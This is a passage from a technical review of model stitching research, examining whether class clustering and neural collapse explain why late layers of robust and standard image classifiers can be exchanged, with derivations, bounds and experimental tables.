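These patterns recurred when Balogh and Jelasity changed one part of the setup at a time. They tried other robust and standard ResNet-18s, a version of the objective based on TRADES, three larger or modified residual architectures on CIFAR10, and networks trained on SVHN, FashionMNIST and MNIST. Most of these checks were single runs. Stitched networks with a robust front model kept more robustness on MNIST than on the other datasets. This may be because many attacks on MNIST alter the black background, and a robust network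 can block them early by filtering out faint changes there.

### The asymmetry and the clustering hypothesis

Late layers from a standard network preserve the robustness of a robust front model, but early layers from a standard network soon destroy the robustness of a robust end model. A simple argument explains the second result. If an attacker can alter a picture of a cat so that its representation at the cut matches that of a dog, the layers after the cut receive the same input for both pictures and must give the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. No stitching layer or end model can fix this, however robust the end model was.

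The first half is the puzzling part. A robust front model limits how far an attack can move a representation, but some movement remains, and the standard network's last layers were not trained to handle it. The early cuts show that the network's middle layers fail to handle it even when the stitching layer is trained against the attack, so an explanation must account for why the last few layers succeed.

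Balogh and Jelasity proposed that clustering explains the difference. In their account, early layers depend mainly on what the input images look like, and late layers mainly on the abstract type of task, here sorting inputs into a fixed number of classes. Robust and standard networks share that task. By the last layers, both have grouped their representations by class, which makes them much easier for a stitching layer to match. The two kinds of network would then differ most in the middle layers, after the low-level processing and before the classes have separated.

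They called this explanation speculative. Their direct evidence was a set of t-SNE plots of the last five blocks of N1 and R1, in which the classes look more clustered in deeper blocks of both networks. Such plots cannot show how tight clusters are, and the paper gives no numerical measure such as V alongside them. They added two indirect tests, one with networks trained on different datasets and one that reconstructed images from stitched networks.

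The researchers stressed that computing time limited their experiments. They trained more than 3,000 stitching layers, about three quarters of them adversarially, which took roughly a year of computing on a single graphics processor. This restricted them to small images and moderately sized networks, and they called for tests on more datasets and architectures. The two donor networks always had the same architecture, so the experiments do not show whether a robust network could use the last layers of a standard network with a different architecture.

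### How much fitting does an exchange need?

If the late representations of two networks differ only in how their clusters are oriented, a map much simpler than a full affine one should be enough to connect them. Several experiments have restricted or removed the map, but all of them used standard networks.

Stitching independently trained networks together without a fitted map fails. Lenc and Vedaldi found an error above 99% on ImageNet's thousand classes. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the cross-entropy between the unfitted stitched network and the end model averaged 4.7 for ResNet-20 and 7.0 for a simple ten-layer network. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have scored 2.3, so the unfitted networks were assigning high probability to the wrong classes.

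When Csiszárik and colleagues restricted direct matching to rotations and reflections, networks stitched at later layers were as accurate as with an unrestricted linear map. Allowing the map to stretch the representation therefore brought no benefit at those layers. The researchers also pushed the entries of the map's matrix towards zero. Once 80% to 90% of the entries were zero, accuracy fell drastically under direct matching, but task loss matching still produced a workable map.

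Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tried a still smaller family of transformations, which can only reorder channels and multiply each by a positive number. They chose it because reordering or rescaling neurons in this way has the same effect before or after a ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Reordering and rescaling a layer's neurons, then undoing the change in the next layer, therefore changes the network's representations but not its outputs.

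Rotating a point before applying a ReLU can give a different result from rotating it afterward. Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which a ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation sends to (0.71, 0.71). Godfrey and colleagues proved that for ReLU, reorderings combined with positive rescalings are the only invertible linear maps that can be moved from one side of the activation to the other.

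They stitched 32 pairs of small convolutional networks, which averaged 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR10. Unrestricted affine maps came close to the original accuracy. Maps that only reorder and rescale the channels lowered accuracy by less than about ten percentage points at all but one of the cuts. For a layer with 512 channels, such a map has 512 adjustable numbers plus the ordering, while a full matrix has 512 times as many. Matrices of rank one did significantly worse despite having about twice as many adjustable numbers as the reordering maps, which suggests that the ordering matters a great deal.

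Much of the difference between two training runs is therefore in the order and scale of the neurons. The remaining gap means that neurons in the two networks do not correspond one to one, and clustering does not require them to. The class means in two networks can form the same shape but be oriented differently relative to the neurons, and reordering neurons cannot generally undo a rotation.

Exchanging last layers without a map can work if the two networks share their early training or their starting weights. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained a network briefly, made two copies, and continued training each copy with its own random order of images. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR10, the shared phase lasted 5 of 160 passes through the data. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the copies shared only their starting weights. The researchers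 then joined the first layers of one copy directly to the last layers of the other.

| Network | Error of the two copies | Stitched, worst cut | Stitched, last cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.9% and 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR10 | 6.9% and 7.1% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | 8.7% and 8.6% | 13.4% | 9.0% |

Cutting at the last point barely raised the error in any of the three networks. In VGG-16, every cut from the ninth convolution onwards gave an error no higher than that of the weaker copy, while the cut after the fifth gave the highest error. We would expect this if late clusters tolerate small mismatches. ResNet-20 fits this explanation less well, since the two cuts before the last one still raised the error to about 12%.

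Such pairs of networks have a property that Zhou and colleagues call layerwise linear feature connectivity. Let $h_\ell(\theta)$ be the representation at layer ℓ of a network with weights θ. For the two copies, with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and any mixing proportion λ between 0 and 1,

$$h_\ell\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)\;\propto\;\lambda\,h_\ell(\theta_A)+(1-\lambda)\,h_\ell(\theta_B)$$

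holds approximately at nearly every layer. Averaging the weights thus gives a network whose representations are, up to scale, the average of the originals. This is surprising because a network is far from linear in its weights. It does not mean that the copies have the same representations, which often differ considerably. The success of the exchange suggests instead that they differ mostly in directions that the next layer ignores. If $W_B$ is that layer's weight matrix in the second copy, then $W_B h_\ell(\theta_A)$ is close to $W_B h_\ell(\theta_B)$.

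Networks trained separately from the start do not normally have this property. Reordering neurons can sometimes produce it, but for ResNet-20 this required 32 times as many channels per layer. Zhou and colleagues report stitching without fitting only for copies that shared the start of their training, so their result doesn't apply to a robust and a standard network trained separately.

Another way to avoid a fitted map is to change the coordinates. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each example by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. If e(x) is the representation of x and $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the anchors, the relative representation is

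$$r(x)=\big(\cos(e(x),e(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(e(x),e(a_m))\big)$$

Suppose one network puts an example at (3, 4) and two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines between the example and the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second network has learned the same layout turned by 90 degrees, with the example at (−4, 3) and the anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosines are the same, so later layers that take cosines as input can work with either network. Moschella and colleagues report swapping later layers in this way between networks that differ in random seed or architecture, for images and for text.

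This method requires last layers trained on relative representations, because ordinary ones take activations as input, not cosines. All the angles between representations must also be nearly the same in both networks. They probably aren't for a robust and a standard network, since Cianfarani and colleagues found very low CKA between the two kinds. Full neural collapse would guarantee matching angles. With ten classes, centred representations and one anchor per class, every example in any network would have a cosine of 1 with its own class's anchor and −1/9 with the others. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) also summarises later work that translates one network's representations directly into another's, using a limited set of matched examples.

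But angles can agree without class clusters. Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec, two published systems that represent words as vectors and had learned from different texts. For about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. After they converted the vectors to relative representations, using 300 randomly chosen anchor words, the average was 0.86. Neither system had learned to sort words into labelled classes, so class clustering cannot be the only reason separately trained networks arrange their examples alike.

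## Why would clustering make the last layers interchangeable?

Clustering would make layers easy to exchange because a tightly clustered representation of K classes is close to being K points, and an affine map can send K separate points almost anywhere. Balogh and Jelasity proposed this idea in words. We can use linear algebra to work out how it would operate and when it should fail.

### Moving the class means

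Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ be the front model's class means at the cut, and let $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_K$ be the points where we want them to land, such as the end model's class means. We need a matrix M and a constant vector t with $M\mu_k+t=\nu_k$ for every class. Put the differences $\mu_k-\mu_K$ into the columns of a matrix D, and the differences $\nu_k-\nu_K$ into the columns of a matrix E. If the K − 1 columns of D are linearly independent, then

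$$M = E\,(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top, \qquad t=\nu_K-M\mu_K$$

is a solution, because it gives MD = E. Mathematicians call means that satisfy this condition affinely independent. For three classes, it says that the means do not lie on one line. It requires at least K − 1 dimensions, so ten classes need nine, and the last two blocks of a ResNet-18 have 512 channels.

The formula works for any targets, so the two sets of means can have different shapes, and we can number the targets in any order. For example, the map can just as well send cats to where the end model puts dogs.

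This M also removes much of the spread within classes, because it sends every direction perpendicular to the differences between class means to zero. With ten classes in 512 dimensions, only spread in the remaining nine directions can make the exchange worse. The NC1 ratio also ignores the other 503 directions, so it is a better guide than V to how easily a layer can be exchanged.

### How much spread an exchange tolerates

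An example of class k has the representation $\mu_k+e$, where e is its deviation from the class mean. The stitching layer sends it to $\nu_k+Me$. Suppose that only a linear classifier follows, with rows $w_j$ and constants $b_j$. The label is certain to be right if

$$\lVert Me\rVert \;<\; \min_{j\neq k}\;\frac{(w_k-w_j)^\top\nu_k+b_k-b_j}{\lVert w_k-w_j\rVert}$$

The numerator is the lead of the correct class over class j at the point $\nu_k$. Dividing by $\lVert w_k-w_j\rVert$ turns this lead into a distance, so the right-hand side is the end model's margin, meaning the distance from $\nu_k$ to the nearest decision boundary. The deviation changes the lead by $(w_k-w_j)^\top Me$, whose size is at most $\lVert w_k-w_j\rVert\,\lVert Me\rVert$. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves the same kind of inequality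 for the shift that an attack causes in a representation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a large deviation that points away from the boundaries leaves the prediction unchanged.

Take three classes in the plane. The front model has its means at (0, 0) for A, (4, 0) for B and (0, 4) for C. The end model has the simplex arrangement used earlier, with means (2, 0), (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3) and classifier rows equal to those means. The map that joins them is

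$$T(u,v)=\big(2-0.75(u+v),\;\;0.433(u-v)\big)$$

and the end model's classifier then gives a point (u, v) the scores 4 − 1.5(u + v) for A, 1.5u − 2 for B and 1.5v − 2 for C. The margin at each target is √3, or 1.73. The map stretches no direction by more than a factor of 1.06, so any example within 1.63 of its class mean is safe.

If each class has four examples, at a distance r above, below, left and right of its mean, the stitched network labels all twelve correctly when r = 1. The class A example closest to being mislabeled is the one at (1, 0), with scores of 2.5, −0.5 and −2.

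With r = 3 the clusters overlap. Class A now has an example at (3, 0), which scores −0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, and class B has an example at (1, 0), which the network labels A. The network mislabels four of the twelve examples. No other affine map could get all twelve right, because the set of points that a linear classifier assigns to one class is convex, and B's example at (1, 0) lies on the line between A's examples at (−3, 0) and (3, 0).

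### Why the exchange needs a fitted map

If both networks have fully collapsed, a much simpler map is enough. If the class means in both networks are centred to sum to zero and all have length $r$, then in a simplex arrangement the inner product of two means is $r^2$ if they are the same and $-r^2/(K-1)$ if they are different. The two sets of means therefore have the same lengths and angles, so a rotation or reflection maps one set onto the other. The definition in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* leaves the size and orientation of the simplex open.

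In the unconstrained features model, rotating all the features and all the classifier rows together changes neither the loss nor the penalties. Two training runs will therefore generally end up with different orientations, and an exchange without a map will fail. Suppose the front model's simplex is the one above turned by 90 degrees, so that class A sits at (0, 2). The end model scores this point 0 for A, 3.46 for B and −3.46 for C. It labels A as B, B as C and C as A, even though the two networks have exactly the same geometry.

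Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, measured how much a map matters for real representations. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations of six pretrained image networks, then combined the classifiers with representations from other networks. They fitted each map, without labels, to pairs of representations of the same image.

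| Dataset | Without exchange | No map | Rotation or reflection | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 95% | 16% | 93% | 92% |
| CIFAR100 | 76% | 7% | 71% | 68% |
| MNIST | 96% | 15% | 91% | 94% |

An affine map can represent any rotation, so its lower scores on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 must come from the fitting. An affine map has more parameters to estimate, and Maiorca and colleagues used only about as many matched pairs as the representations had dimensions. The six networks were general-purpose encoders, not classifiers for these datasets, so clusters formed by training on the same labels cannot be the whole reason a rotation worked.

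Collapse can even make it harder to align two networks without matched pairs. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) describes a method that finds a rotation between two networks without information about which representations come from the same image. In many cases, stitching with this rotation was about as accurate as stitching with one fitted to 1,024 matched pairs. This could not happen with perfectly collapsed classes of equal size. Any reordering of a simplex's corners is a rotation or reflection, so the geometry alone could not show which corner belongs to cats. The representations must have contained irregularities that distinguished the classes.

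### At the penultimate layer, stitching tests only the front model

Right before the end model's linear classifier, task loss matching amounts to training a linear probe, so a successful exchange there requires neither clusters nor any similarity between the networks. If the K rows of the classifier matrix W are linearly independent, we can reproduce a probe Ph + p exactly with

$$M=W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}P,\qquad t=W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}(p-b)$$

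Under neural collapse, the rows of W add up to zero, so W has rank K − 1 rather than K. The construction still works with the pseudoinverse of W. The stitched network then reproduces the probe's scores up to a constant shared by all K classes, which does not change the predicted labels or probabilities.

A matrix of random numbers with K rows and at least K columns almost certainly has rank K, so we could replace the end model's trained classifier with random numbers without changing the best accuracy that task loss matching can reach. That accuracy measures how well flat boundaries separate the front model's classes, and it depends on the end model only through the rank of W. This argument does not apply to direct matching.

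Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved a version of this result for squared error. If both networks end in a linear layer, the best stitched network has the same expected error as the front model with its own best linear layer. They state this generally holds when the end model has at least as many features as outputs. The proof also needs the end model's matrix to have full rank.

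### A possible reason why robustness survives

The margin condition also suggests why a robust front model keeps its robustness when a standard network supplies the last layers. This is an interpretation of the stitching results, not a finding of Balogh and Jelasity. If an attack on the image moves the front model's representation by $a$, the label stays correct as long as $\lVert M(e+a)\rVert$ is smaller than the end model's margin. The end model's weakness to attacks on pixels doesn't matter, because the layers that an attacker would exploit are no longer in the network.

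In the example with r = 1, every representation within 1.63 of its class mean is safe, so an attack can shift any example's representation by up to 0.63 without changing its label. A robust front model can keep the shift a within such a limit. In a standard front model, the attack can shift the representation of a class A example by about 4, onto the mean of class B, and no end model can tell it from a real example of B, however wide its margins are.

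Experiments that retrain the last layers fit this account. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took robust networks for CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, reset their last layers and retrained only those on ordinary images. Robust accuracy did not fall when they retrained just the final layers, but it dropped suddenly as they included more blocks. They also trained linear classifiers for CIFAR10 on two frozen networks that had learned CIFAR100, one robust and one standard. Under attack, the classifier on the robust network labelled 17.7% of images correctly, and the one on the standard network labelled none correctly. At the penultimate layer, this kind of retraining is equivalent to stitching.

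Nern and colleagues also bounded how much an attack can increase the loss of a linear classifier on a frozen representation. The increase is at most a constant times the average distance that the attack can move the representation, and the constant grows with the classifier's weights. In tests with two robust networks and three datasets, the bound always held but was 12 to 55 times larger than the actual increase. Every image that satisfied the margin condition was robust, but so were many that did not. The bounds therefore support the direction of the argument but are too loose to predict how much robustness an exchange will keep.

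A robust front model does not guarantee a robust result, because M can amplify a small movement. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) found that retraining the linear classifier of robust networks on ordinary images sometimes raised plain accuracy noticeably but cut robust accuracy by even more. Training on ordinary images can reward this amplification, as in the earlier example with a fragile feature, and the margin condition can then fail without any increase in a.

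*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) also offers some theoretical support, using a simplified model in which each input combines a few hidden features. A new classifier trained on ordinary data can be vulnerable to attack if the representation it uses came from ordinary training. If adversarial training has made each neuron in the representation respond to a single feature, the new classifier inherits the robustness.

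### What the argument predicts

The argument depends on the number of classes, the tightness of the front model's clusters and the end model's margins, but not on the content of the images. It therefore leads to predictions that would be surprising if an exchange required both networks to recognise the same features:

- Permuted labels should work. We can train the stitching layer so that the end model answers "dog" for every cat and "truck" for every dog. If both networks have a simplex arrangement, this reordering is another rotation or reflection, so the margins stay the same.
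- Unrelated tasks should work, provided that they have equally many classes. The end model can have learned to sort house numbers while the front model sorts animals and vehicles.
- Artificial clusters should work. We can draw K random points, scatter noise around them and feed the result to the stitching layer in place of any network's representation. In enough dimensions, random points are almost certain to be affinely independent.
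- Overlapping clusters should fail, and accuracy should decline gradually as more deviations exceed the margin.

Balogh and Jelasity tested the second prediction, and Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested versions of all four.

The argument also requires only the front model to have clusters. The target $\nu_k$ could be the end model's representation of a single cat picture instead of a class mean, as long as the end model labels that picture correctly by some margin. Late layers of one network should therefore often fit much earlier layers of another. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports such matches, although the researchers had expected each layer to match only its neighbours. They gave a similar explanation, that the stitching layer only has to pass on the class. Balogh and Jelasity consider this flexibility a weakness of task loss matching, since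 a good similarity measure should identify the layers that correspond.

### Where the argument weakens

At early cuts, the classes overlap and the deviations are too large for the margin condition. Yet when Balogh and Jelasity fitted the stitching layer on ordinary images, the stitched networks kept their plain accuracy at every cut, so clustering cannot explain the early successes. The layers after an early cut can still separate the classes if the front model passes on information in a form they can use. Similar low-level features in both networks would be a more likely reason for these successes.

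Nonlinear layers after the cut also make the margin harder to determine. The region around $\nu_k$ that the end model assigns to class k can have any shape, and its boundary may come very close to $\nu_k$ in some directions. A cautious estimate uses a Lipschitz constant κ, an upper limit on how much the later layers can magnify a distance. We get κ by multiplying the limits for each layer, so five layers that each magnify distances at most threefold give κ = $3^5$ = 243. The real margin may be much wider than this estimate, but we would have to measure it.

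Convolutional networks add another restriction. The stitching layer applies the same matrix at every position of the grid, while each class has a different mean at each position. To reproduce the end model's means exactly, one map with c input channels has to send a separate point to its target for every combination of class and position. An affine map can place at most c + 1 points freely. In the usual version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR10, the numbers are as follows:

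| Blocks | Channels | Grid | Class means over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 64 | 32 × 32 | 10,240 |
| 3 and 4 | 128 | 16 × 16 | 2,560 |
| 5 and 6 | 256 | 8 × 8 | 640 |
| 7 and 8 | 512 | 4 × 4 | 160 |

The map has enough freedom to place every mean only in the last two blocks. Matching every mean exactly is a stricter requirement than necessary, since the labels can be right without an exact match and the network averages over all positions after block 8. But the count suggests that late layers might be easier to exchange partly because the stitching layer has more channels and fewer positions to match, and not only because the classes are better clustered.

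With more than c + 1 classes, the same limit applies even without a grid. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 has only 512 dimensions. Suppose four classes sit at the corners of a square, in the order A, B, C, D. The diagonals AC and BD share a midpoint, and they still share one after any affine map. If the end model also has its four classes at the corners of a square and chooses the nearest corner, an affine map can match the classes in their original order, but not with the labels A and B swapped. The swap would require A and C to land on one side of the square and B and D on the opposite side, so the two diagonals would no longer share a midpoint. With many classes and few dimensions, permuted labels should therefore be harder to fit than the natural ones.

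### A bound from kernel alignment

Insulla and colleagues also derived a bound for cuts with nonlinear layers after them. It doesn't mention clusters. Instead, it limits the stitched network's error by how well a linear map can predict the end model's representation from the front model's. Let $R_g$ be the end model's expected squared error, $R_F$ that of the best stitched network, and κ the Lipschitz constant of the end model's layers after the cut. The prediction error is

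$$\tilde A=\min_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert M f_{\le i}(x)-g_{\le j}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

and their bound is equivalent to

$$\sqrt{R_F}\;\le\;\sqrt{R_g}+\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}$$

The proof first shows that the outputs differ by at most κ times the distance between the mapped representation and the end model's own. The square root of the stitched network's error therefore exceeds the square root of the end model's error by at most this difference. For example, $R_g = 0.04$, κ = 2 and $\tilde A = 0.01$ give $R_F \le 0.16$.

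$\tilde A$ is related to kernel alignment because it depends on how much the main patterns of variation across examples overlap in the two networks. CKA also measures this overlap, but it weights each pair of patterns by their strength in both networks, while $\tilde A$ weights them only by their strength in the end model. A stretched axis in the front model can therefore lower CKA without affecting $\tilde A$, so low CKA between a robust and a standard network doesn't rule out an easy exchange.

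If both networks have collapsed onto centred simplex arrangements for the same classes, $\tilde A$ is zero and the stitched network's squared error is no higher than the end model's. Otherwise, the bound can be too pessimistic. For example, the front model may have collapsed while the end model still has some spread within its classes. The front model cannot predict that spread, so $\tilde A$ equals the variance within the end model's classes, even if every mapped example lands on the right class mean and gets the right label.

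The bound assumes squared error, whereas most classifiers train with cross-entropy. It also assumes a finite κ, and in a deep network κ may be so large that the bound is not useful. The restriction to linear maps matters less, since a similar bound holds for any larger family of maps. The result covers only ordinary inputs, so it does not address robust accuracy.

Insulla and colleagues point out that good alignment implies that stitching will work, but stitching can also work without it. For example, when the labels are permuted, the stitching map that fits them sends cats to the end model's representation of dogs. That is far from the end model's own representation of cats, so the map's success doesn't depend on a good match between the two representations.

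Applying the bound requires estimating alignment from a limited set of images. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator when we see only a sample of inputs and neurons. For stitching, it is simpler to fit M on one set of images and measure its squared error on another. Apart from sampling error, this error cannot be lower than $\tilde A$, so using it in the bound is conservative.

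## Do experiments support clustering as the explanation?

Experiments support part of the clustering explanation. Tight clusters are enough to make the last layers of a classifier exchangeable, even when the clusters consist of random numbers. Nobody has shown that clustering is why the exchange works between real networks such as R1 and N1.

The clustering explanation could be right in three senses. Clustering is sufficient if an exchange works whenever the front model's representation is tightly clustered by class. It is necessary if no exchange works without it. It is the actual cause for a particular pair of networks if their exchange would have worked less well with a front model that was equally accurate but whose representation was less clustered.

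### Networks trained on unrelated images

If clustering is enough to explain layer transfer, the end model should not need to have been trained on the front model's classes. Balogh and Jelasity tested this by stitching the CIFAR10 networks N1 and R1 to a standard SVHN network in both orders, using task loss matching on unaltered images. CIFAR10 and SVHN both have ten classes but contain very different images.

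In the first experiment, the stitching layer was fitted on the front model's dataset. When the front model was trained on CIFAR10, the last layers came from a network trained only on house numbers, so the output for the digit 0 had to represent airplanes. The stitched network kept its accuracy on the front model's task when the two networks were joined in the last few layers, as the clustering argument predicts.

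They then fitted the stitching layer on the end model's dataset, and this time the early layers were interchangeable. The first layers of a network trained on photographs could replace those of a network trained on house numbers. Class clusters cannot explain this, because the front model never learned the end model's classes.

Results were similar in single runs with VGG-11 on the same two datasets, and with VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Stitching generally worked better when the front model was trained on the harder dataset. When it was trained on the easier one, the last layers were still exchangeable, but the early layers were not.

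Smith and colleagues also stitched together networks whose training data differed more. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound) and used it as the end model for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They fitted the stitching layer on ten ImageNet classes. They also exchanged layers between an ImageNet network and one trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset that Robert Geirhos and colleagues made by repainting the pictures so that texture no longer reveals the class. The table gives the percentage of images that each stitched network labelled correctly, by the position of the cut. The last column gives the accuracy that Smith and colleagues required for a success.

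| Front model, end model | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, bird song | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet, Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized, ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The bird-song result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The stitched network passes the required accuracy only when the stitch is at the classifier, where stitching amounts to training a linear probe and the bird-song network contributes nothing. The required accuracy is also the bird-song network's accuracy on bird songs, a different task from classifying ImageNet pictures, so a stitched network could pass it and still be less accurate than the front model.

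The Stylized front model failed at every cut. Smith and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's weakness, since it labels only 56.2% of stylized pictures correctly. The best stitched network reached 49.2%, so most of the gap to 76.1% existed before stitching. But the model's weakness doesn't explain why accuracy was only 30.3% at the cut before block 4. The classes may not have separated by that point. Or the fitting may have missed a better map, since Smith and colleagues ran each of these experiments once, for 20 passes through the data, without tuning.

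They could also have called the Stylized exchange a success if they had only required the stitched network to outperform the ImageNet network alone. The ImageNet network labels 7.2% of stylized pictures correctly, and the stitched network did better at every cut.

### Networks that use colour and networks that use shape

With natural images, nobody knows exactly which features a network relies on. Smith and colleagues therefore built versions of MNIST in which they controlled this. In the version they call Correlated, each digit always appears on its own background colour, so a network can classify the picture by either. They trained the networks themselves on other versions:

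- Digit: the label is the digit, and the background colour is random.
- Colour: the label is the background colour, and the digit is random.
- Colour-Only: the label is the colour, and the picture contains no digit.

They then stitched these ResNet-18 networks together using Correlated images. The Digit network alone labelled 97.8% of these correctly. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when a Colour or Colour-Only network was the front model and the cut came before the first block, and it stayed above 97.8% at every later cut. So a network that had learned only colours could supply the first layers of one that had learned only shapes.

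The result held for most cuts in VGG19 networks. In a small network modelled on LeNet, an early digit-reading network, the Colour front model reached only 77% at the first two cuts but about 98% at the last two. The end model alone reached 88.2%. Penalising large weights in the stitching layer made no difference unless the penalty was so strong that a network no longer worked even when stitched to itself.

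One objection is that the Colour network may pass on some information about shape, which the Digit network could then use. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a network trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST as the end model, and fitted and tested the stitching layer on plain patches of colour with no digits. The stitched network scored 100% at every cut.

This result doesn't depend on anything the front model has learned, since an untrained front model also scored 100% at every cut. The patches form ten groups before they enter any network, because each class has one base colour that varies by about 10%, and random layers preserve these groups well enough for that score. Smith and colleagues argue that this fits the clustering explanation, because the representations remain clustered. As evidence, they trained linear probes on untrained networks, and the probes separated the colours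 perfectly.

Those probes measure linear separability, not clustering. The difference matters little for colour patches, which are clustered from the start, but it matters for greyscale digits. On an untrained ResNet-18, a probe labelled 97.9% of the digits correctly before the first block and 82.9% before the classifier. These layers had not been trained to pull images of the same digit together, so separability may have allowed some of the exchanges with untrained front models.

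Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, repeated the test with photographs. They added coloured pixels to CIFAR10 pictures so that the colour revealed the class, and trained a ResNet-18 on them. The network relied so heavily on these pixels that it scored barely above chance on unaltered pictures. They then stitched it to an ordinary CIFAR10 network, using pictures with the added pixels so that each network had the information it depended on. At late cuts, the stitched network's predictions agreed closely with the end model's.

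The result also held with direct matching, which ignores the labels. Class clusters can explain this. If both networks place each class near a single point, an affine map can predict one network's representation from the other's, even though one network identifies the classes from a pixel and the other from the object.

Smith and colleagues also found that their own test is easy to pass. When they stitched the Digit network to itself, its accuracy on Correlated images rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitching layer itself can raise accuracy. Comparing accuracies can also lead to a contradiction. The Colour-Only network improved the Digit network, which would normally mean that the Colour-Only network has the better representation, but the Digit network also improved the Colour-Only network, from 68.6% to 98.5%.

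### Labels shifted by one

If late layers receive little more than ten clusters, it should not matter which cluster goes with which output. Smith and colleagues tested this by cutting a greyscale MNIST network, stitching it back to itself, and moving every label up by one. The stitching layer had to make the end model output 1 for every picture of a 0, and 2 for every picture of a 1.

The stitched network reached its usual accuracy when the cut was late in the network, but always lost some accuracy when the cut was early. In the one network tested with every shift, all the other shifts except zero gave similar results. With plain colour patches, the exchange could succeed perfectly even when the cut was before the first block.

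In this test, both halves come from the same network and the images stay the same. With unshifted labels, the identity map would restore the original network at every cut, so any loss must come from the changed pairing of classes and outputs. At an early cut, the later layers still have to recognise the digit from its strokes, and an affine map cannot turn the strokes of a 0 into those of a 1. At a late cut, the map only has to move each class's cluster to the position of the next class's cluster. Colour patches are clustered from the start, which would explain why they can be relabelled at any depth.

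### Clusters made of random noise

Finally, Smith and colleagues removed the front model. They drew one random point for each of ten classes, scattered 6,000 examples around each point, and fed these examples to the stitching layer in place of a representation. Although the examples didn't come from images or a network, the Digit network classified them at least as accurately as it classified real pictures, wherever they entered the network.

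Smith and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 random clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which labels 76.13% of photographs correctly. On the random clusters, the stitched network scored 4.77% with the stitch before the first block, 4.11% before the second, 96.59% before the third and 100% at every later position. Stitching also worked with only ten, five or two clusters, and they found that fewer clusters were easier to fit.

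These results show that clusters can be sufficient for exchange at late cuts. Loose clusters cannot explain why exchange failed at the first two cuts, because the random clusters were equally tight at every cut. A likelier reason is that the stitching layer had too little freedom. Before the first block, a ResNet-50 has 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, so the stitching layer can place at most 65 points freely and has to use the same rule at every grid position. Later cuts have more channels and a smaller grid. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might also have helped.

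VGG19 networks gave less consistent results. Random clusters worked with networks trained on the Digit and Correlated images, but accuracy varied widely for networks trained on colours. In the worst case, repeated attempts scored between 40% and 80%. Smith and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The grid in an early VGG19 layer has about 21 times as many positions as the one in the comparable ResNet-18 layer, and VGG19 lacks residual connections.

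A further experiment tested whether the tightness of the clusters matters. It used two ResNet-18 networks cut before the third block, and increased the noise around each random point while keeping the class centres fixed.

| End model | Its own images | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.9 | Noise 0.99 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Colour-Only | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 96.6% |

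Accuracy fell as the noise grew, which Smith and colleagues take as support for clustering, but the fall was small for such a large change in noise. They make each class centre a list of random values between 0 and 1, then create each example by adding normally distributed noise to every value and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. The original experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, for which V is about 0.06, while at a standard deviation of 1, V is about 7.5. A typical example then lies almost three times as far from its own class mean as that mean lies from the mean of another class.

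By the definition used so far, these classes are no longer clustered, but the stitched networks still label about 96% of the examples correctly. They can do this because the noise is spread over all 2,048 values of the representation (128 channels on a 4 × 4 grid), so little of it lies along the line between two class means. The means are about 6.9 apart, and the noise along that line has a standard deviation of about 0.4. A linear classifier with access to all 2,048 values would therefore make almost no mistakes. The stitched networks' errors probably arise because the stitching layer must apply the same small map at every position.

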